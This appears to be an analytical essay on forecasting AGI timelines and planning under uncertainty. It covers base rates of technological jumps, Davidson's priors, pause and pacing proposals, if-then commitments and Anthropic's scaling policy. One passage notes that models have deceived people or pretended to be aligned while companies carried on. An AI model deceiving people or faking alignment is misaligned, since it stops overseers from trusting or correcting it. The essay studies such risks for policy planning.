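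In this model, the chance of AGI arriving is 2% a year, so the average wait is always 50 years, even on the day before it arrives. A forecaster who said "about fifty years" that day would look as foolish as Wilbur Wright without having made a mistake.

### How often technologies jump

One way to choose the yearly chance is to look at records of past inventions. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that large sudden jumps are rare in technology generally, and that the arguments for AGI being an exception are unconvincing, though not decisively so.

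The group later examined 38 technological trends and found ten clear events that each added more than a century's worth of progress at the previous rate. The first nuclear weapons, for example, were thousands of times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, after chemical explosives had taken about a thousand years to improve fourfold. On average, each trend had a 0.1% chance of such a jump per year, or 0.3% over three years. This is probably too high for a typical technology, since people had suggested many of the trends because they suspected a jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies over their whole histories, of which perhaps four would count as large and clear by AI Impacts' standard. The two AI trends among AI Impacts' 38, chess and image recognition, were fairly smooth.

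These figures are good evidence against AGI appearing out of nowhere, but they leave out two important possibilities. One is a smaller jump. AI Impacts looked only for jumps of at least ten years' progress, and a thousandfold saving in training compute would amount to three to six years. Such a saving could still bring AGI forward from 2033 to 2029.

Steady progress can also have sudden effects when it crosses a threshold. Ships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919, when two pilots flew across at about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record until they could fly the whole distance. AI research might have a similar threshold, if progress stays limited by the tasks that people still do and accelerates once AI can do them all. Anyone following the range of aeroplanes could have seen the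 1919 record coming, and following which research tasks AI still can't do might give similar warning.

### A number from seventy years of failure

Another approach starts from the fact that people have tried and failed to build AGI since 1956. Laplace's rule of succession is a poor way to estimate the chance of success from such a record, because it assumes an even chance of success on the first try. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that in 1956 the rule would have implied a 91% chance of AGI within ten years.

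Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, the Open Philanthropy report that gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, replaces the even chance with a more realistic one. If the chance on the first try was 1 in *X*, then after *n* failures the chance of success within the next *m* tries is

*m* / (*X* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

This is the simplest version of his method. To choose *X*, he considered how long serious scientific fields took to achieve other ambitious goals, how often technologies have transformed work and society, and how long famous mathematical conjectures stayed open. He favoured values between 100 and 1,000, with 300 in the middle, and thought anything below 50 or above 3,000 hard to justify. In the table, each calendar year from 1957 counts as one try.

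| Chance in the first year | Chance for 1960–1962 | Chance for 2027–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| 1 in 300 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The objection about 1960 is weaker than it looks. Using the middle value, the forecast in 1960 should have been about 1%, and the decades without AGI since then don't show that it was unreasonable. They lower the figure only to 0.8%. Anyone who argues for a much lower figure must either have expected from the start that AGI would take many centuries or have other evidence about how far away it is.

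However, calendar years are a poor measure of effort when the field is growing this fast. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in total research work, or in the compute used for the largest training run, as one try. This avoids treating a fixed amount of computing as equally important in 1960 and today. His middle estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8% when he counted research work, and to 15% with compute. If the same ratios hold for the next three years, the 0.8% estimate becomes about 1.6% with research work or 3% with compute.

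The true ratios are probably higher, because effort has grown faster than Davidson expected. He assumed that spending on computation would reach $1 billion in 2036 and then stay there. At $2 per H100 hour, a run of the size Nesov estimates for 2026 would already cost about $900 million.

A rate of 2% a year, or about 6% over three years, is therefore towards the high end of what the historical record supports, but growth in effort makes it defensible. The record alone gives something like 1% to 5%. That range already includes the ordinary routes to AGI, so adding all of it to an estimate based on current trends would count some futures twice.

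The method also doesn't account for what AI can do. In 2022, Epoch AI listed this as a reason to think its near-term probabilities were too high, since the systems of the time were far less capable than AGI. Now that models can do a week's software work and prove famous conjectures, this omission more likely makes the probabilities too low.

### The warnings so far

In 2017 Yudkowsky wrote that sceptical researchers seemed to be waiting for their own work to stop feeling difficult and for AI to seem smart in conversation. He expected neither to happen before AGI arrived. Both have since happened in part. People talk to AI every day, and AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation now work more hours than the staff do. Unless AGI is already here, which few people believe, AI has given more warning than he expected.

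He was more accurate about how people would respond. He thought that even after a flood of papers in which AI met one frightening challenge after another, cautious experts would say only that AGI might be 15 years away. AI has since disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, yet in June, after that result, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still expected AGI in 2050. AI then proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in November. According to *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, AI has passed the benchmarks that people once proposed as alarms, and few took this to mean that AGI was imminent.

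People have acted on some of the warnings. The same article describes a significant increase in attention to AI safety after ChatGPT's release, and *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, says a large and quickly growing number of scientists are raising the alarm. But companies have responded to AI's progress by spending more to speed it up, and no international agreement limits the size of a training run.

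Grace points out that people build fire alarms, and that a threshold chosen in advance can make it easier to act without seeming afraid. Anthropic's warning threshold for a doubling in its rate of progress is somewhat like such an alarm, but by November the company and outside researchers still disagreed about whether Anthropic had already crossed it.

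## What each view implies for planning

Anyone waiting for an alarm still has to decide what to do in the meantime, and that depends on how likely they think an early arrival is. For example, one planner may have ruled out transformative AI before 2030, another may have a broad distribution over arrival dates, like Ord's, and a third may expect it within two years.

These planners' timelines are closer together than "short" and "long" timelines used to be. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes the change in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025). Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought human-level AI might be 10 or 20 years away, so the world should start preparing. People with long timelines saw no sign of it in the next 30 years and thought preparation was premature. Toner points out that industry leaders and well-known sceptics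 now mostly give dates between three and 20 years away. A sceptic who expects human-level AI in 15 years therefore has a reason to prepare that only people with short timelines used to have. One reader objected that this describes people who work in technology, and that a room of computational physicists had recently laughed at the idea of AI taking their jobs.

Ruling out transformative AI before 2030 is a poor reason to do nothing. If someone's lower bound for its arrival is 2030 and their median is 2032, a five-year project that starts now will finish at the end of 2031, which could already be too late.

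### Three plans

| | Ruled out before 2030 | Broad distribution | Expects it within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Foundational work that may take a decade | Foundational work, plus tests and safeguards for current models | Methods that companies can use on next year's models |
| Regulation | Laws written slowly, after consultation | Modest laws now, with stronger powers ready for use | An immediate slowdown, then a treaty |
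| Careers | PhDs, or a long climb through government | Different people prepare for different dates | Jobs that give influence by 2027 |
| Institutions | New agencies and research fields | The same, plus emergency plans | Existing bodies, because new ones take too long |
| Loss if wrong | AI arrives before any safeguard is ready | Too little spent on whichever date turns out to be right | Abandoned slow projects, wasted money and lost credibility |

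Career plans depend on age and position as well as on timelines. A first-year student can't have much influence by 2027, whatever they believe about timelines, while a senior official could do a lot in a year. Regulation causes the most conflict because a country can have only one law on whether companies may train larger models, whereas researchers can more easily divide their work between early and late dates.

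### What a lower bound is worth

Suppose a quick project yields 1 unit of benefit whenever transformative AI arrives. A slow project yields 5 units, but nothing if AI arrives early. Work in worlds with an early arrival counts *k* times as much, perhaps because fewer people have prepared for them. If *p* is the probability of an early arrival, the quick project is worth *pk* + (1 − *p*) on average and the slow one 5(1 − *p*). The quick project is better when

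*k* > 4(1 − *p*)/*p*

| Probability of early arrival | The quick project wins if *k* is above |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 16 |
| 14% (Ord's, by the end of 2029) | 25 |
| 5% | 76 |
| 1% | 396 |

A lower bound affects this choice only for some values of *k*. If *k* is 10, the slow project is better at both 14% and 1%, so proving the stronger bound would not change the plan. If *k* is 100, the bound does change the plan. A planner who then believes 1% when the right figure is 14% picks the slow project and gives up about 10.6 units on average, while one who makes the opposite mistake picks the quick project and gives up only about 3.

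A funder with many projects can split its budget between quick and slower ones. Suppose each kind has diminishing returns, so that four times the money yields only twice the benefit. With *k* at 10, the best share of the budget for quick projects is 83% if early arrival has a 50% chance, 22% if it has a 14% chance, and 5% if it has a 1% chance. For such a funder, lowering the upper bound on that chance from 14% to 1% is valuable mostly because it frees about a sixth of the budget for slower work.

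Nobody has measured *k*, and people who agree about dates can disagree about it a lot. One reply to Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that most people should focus on early dates. Its writer gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years, and thinks an early arrival would be riskier, but also easier to plan for because less will have changed. The writer also expects work aimed at early dates to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late dates would be if AI comes early. That would further strengthen the case for quick projects.

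*k* could also be low in early worlds for some kinds of work. If solving alignment takes ten years, another alignment project does little good in a world where transformative AI arrives in two. Another reply concludes that people worried about early arrival should put more of their effort into delaying it. So *k* has to be estimated separately for each kind of work, and it may be much higher for a slowdown campaign than for a research programme.

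### Ord's advice

In Forethought's essay, Ord expects governments to make two mistakes. One is to treat uncertainty as permission to pick whichever date is convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't because experts also find no eruption credible. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to go away. Ord thinks it probably won't until the events are upon us, when only crude responses will be left.

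He advises people to hedge towards early arrival by giving early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify, because we are least prepared for them. He strongly recommends this for governments, academics and civil society, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone from hedging towards early arrival to betting on it.

Late arrival also requires different preparations, because the world will have changed. If transformative AI comes in 2028, the president, the leading companies and the main technologies will probably be the ones we have now. By 2035, a market crash might have eliminated some of the leading companies, China might have built a strong chip industry of its own, and unemployment might have changed what voters want from regulation. Ord therefore wants planners to take more interest in policies that look impossible today, and less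 in ones designed around today's companies. He would also be slower to compromise his values to please whoever is currently in charge.

Ord wants the community to keep some slow projects, such as founding organisations, training students and building research fields. Ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to start the field of AI governance, which Ord hadn't heard of. It now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined.

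Ord's most precise example is a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real impact. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, which leaves the book with 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. A slow project then has to be only 1.25 times as good as a quick one to be worth choosing, but this assumes *k* is 1. If *k* is 10, the slow project has to be 3.5 times as good. Ord acknowledges that work is more valuable now because the area is neglected, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of being late. Overall, he guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

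Ord also warns against naming a single year, because people will dismiss whoever named it if the year passes without transformative AI arriving. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues had to add a note to *AI 2027* (2025) seven months after publication, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. For policymakers, Ord suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.

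### The case for slowing down now

The AI Futures Project thinks hedging is no longer enough. After METR's findings led the group to move its forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher into 2027, Lifland and colleagues said that pausing or substantially slowing frontier development was incredibly urgent. They argue that companies are not on track to align such a system, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself.

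They would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If China refused a deal and seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which negotiations succeed and countries delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public.

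In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) agrees that companies need to slow down but calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be made safe. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The laws would also make a company that trains a much more capable model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait voluntarily.

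Lifland supports the idea and has modelled how much time it would gain.

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days after every improvement, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continued, would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low. All these figures are medians of wide distributions. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per generation of models absurdly short. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations separate us from the dangerous level, in which case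 the waits would add up to 84 days. A few months would be long enough to test a model more thoroughly, but not to do the research that Lifland thinks is needed.

The main political objection to a pause is that it would be one-sided. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the Trump administration holds that the United States can't pause because China won't. This objection applies to a unilateral pause, which the AI Futures Project would support only to gain time for a deal.

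### What false alarms cost

A pause that proves unnecessary delays new medicines and costs investors money. It can also make people less likely to heed the next warning. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, and demanded extreme action without evidence to justify it. He thinks a backlash was inevitable. One defender of later pauses argues that a global pause in 2023 would have barely reduced the risk of catastrophe, and that researchers would have lost several years of learning from better models.

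A simple model shows when the loss of credibility is worth risking. Suppose a campaigner can demand drastic action now or wait until 2030. If they act now and AI doesn't arrive early, governments become less likely to respond to the next demand, by some fraction *c*. Acting now saves the early worlds and reduces the chance of success in the late ones, so it is worthwhile if

*c* < *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the chance of early arrival is 50%, the campaigner should act now, however much credibility they might lose. At Ord's 14%, they should act now only if a false alarm would reduce the chance of a later response by less than 16%. At 1%, the limit is about 1%. These limits rise if the campaigner gives more weight to scenarios where AI arrives early. Stating the warning as a probability also strengthens the case for acting now, because 2029 passing without transformative AI wouldn't prove a 14% forecast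 wrong.

The model also shows why a planner should be careful about acting on one group's latest forecast. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told senators on 30 September that companies had about a 50% chance of automating AI research by the end of 2028. Six weeks later, his team's forecast had moved to 2027. Passing a law takes longer than six weeks, so a plan that only makes sense for one of those dates could be out of date before anyone carries it out.

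Some preparations are worth making whether transformative AI has a 5% or a 50% chance of arriving within the next few years, because little is wasted if it comes later. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies in July 2026, asks the US government to support one such preparation, an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. It says that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the technical and governance tools for doing so together don't exist. For example, any enforced halt would require records of who owns which chips, and these would take years to compile.

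### Plans triggered by evidence

Planners who disagree about dates can also agree in advance on what would change their minds. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises of the form "if a model can do X, then we will have safeguard Y in place". Its example is AI that could spread expertise in weapons of mass destruction. A company or regulator would define a tripwire, meaning a capability that calls for extra protection, and wouldn't impose difficult and costly safeguards on models that lack that capability. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) lists six capabilities that might deserve such preparation. A sceptic can accept such a promise because it will require little if the capability never appears.

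Such promises have a discouraging record. In its original 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous, on the grounds that competitors would proceed anyway. Karnofsky, who advocated the change, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if others didn't make similar commitments. He concedes that readers could easily have thought the promises were binding.

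*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a related complaint about the whole industry. Someone listing signs in 2020 that should trigger a pause might well have included AI that deceives people or pretends to be aligned. Models have since done this, or come close, and companies have carried on. People tend to judge a sign less alarming once it has appeared, which is the main reason to write down the response in advance, along with the sign.

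*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared one such trigger met, its threshold for a doubling in its rate of progress, in a filing to investors on 10 November 2026. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Its policy allows this because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had added to the same filing that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

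Under the policy, Anthropic now plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both staff and models. It also plans more ambitious security research and systematic tests of alignment. It recommends stronger measures for the industry as a whole, but says it can't commit to following them alone. Its own plans don't include a pause. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company will publish a framework on the pace of development by that January deadline, so the trigger was met about two months before the part of the response that deals with speed was due.

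A trigger is early enough if

lead time > time to notice + time to decide + time to act

METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved doubted it. If it had, the company took 118 days to say so and will have taken 184 days to publish its framework. Lifland and colleagues' simplest extrapolation puts a superhuman AI researcher as early as July 2027, a year after that possible crossing. About half of that year would then have passed before the company had a policy on pace, leaving about six months to reach an international agreement.

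Planners can gain time by choosing an earlier sign, but earlier signs give more false alarms. The indicator in the Bayes' rule example raised the probability of an early arrival only to 53%, so a government that halted all training at that sign would be wrong nearly half the time. It could reasonably use the same sign to start monthly reporting or a 60-day waiting period, which are easy to reverse, and reserve a halt for a sign that rarely gives false alarms.

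It also matters who decides whether the trigger has fired. A company that judges this for itself loses money if it admits crossing its threshold, and falls behind competitors if it acts. *Coordinated Pausing* sets out four ways to handle this. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure when a model fails a safety evaluation, or agree in advance to pause together. They could let a single auditor test everyone's models and make the decision, or the law could require both the tests and the pause. Each version depends less on goodwill than the one before, but takes longer to set up. A planner who expects transformative AI within two years may have to settle for the voluntary ones.

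### What laboratories could disclose

Good triggers need data that AI companies mostly keep to themselves. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and what follows from it. Four of them bear directly on whether an early arrival can be ruled out:

- how a company divides its computing power between experiments, training and customers
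- how researchers spend their time
- how research spending is split between computing and people
- how well people, with and without AI, and AI alone do on the same research tasks, in randomised trials

Reporting how computing power is divided would probably help most for the least effort. A quarterly index of experiment compute, with January 2025 set at 100, would largely settle Tadepalli's doubts about what caused Anthropic's acceleration, without revealing how many chips the company has. Chan and colleagues count this among the fairly straightforward measures, while randomised trials take much more work. They also ask governments to set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide an acceleration at a single company, the case that matters most here.

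METR says redactions kept it from describing some evidence, including Anthropic's forecasts for future models. Anthropic declared its threshold met partly because of these forecasts, so outsiders can't judge the declaration without seeing them. If the company published even a range for the benchmark scores it expects in six months, anyone could later check how accurate the forecast was.

Naam wants Anthropic to publish figures on real work, as OpenAI and Google do. He calls its redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. He also asks for a "race to the top" on transparency, borrowing Amodei's phrase for competition over safety.

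*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside investigators should publish their evidence as well as their conclusions. Companies mostly learn about one another's safety methods from public documents, because sharing them privately is legally and socially difficult. Publication also brings in scientists who don't profit from faster AI development, and lets readers judge the investigators' work. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a far more radical proposal from *AI 2040*, under which everyone could see the training code and results that any AI researcher can see.

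Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is a serious objection to publishing training methods, but a much weaker objection to publishing an index of experiment compute or a success rate. Companies are unlikely to publish unflattering figures regularly unless they have to. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

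The planning example gives a rough idea of what such data would be worth. Suppose a planner with *k* at 10 gives early arrival a 14% chance, and a disclosure would either lower this to 5% or raise it to 40%. For the average to stay at 14%, the drop has to be about three times as likely as the rise. Without the disclosure, the planner picks the slow project, which returns 4.3 units on average. With it, they switch to the quick project if the chance rises to 40%, which raises their average return to 4.7. Every planner in the same position would gain nearly 10%, but only if the data comes out before they commit to a five-year project.
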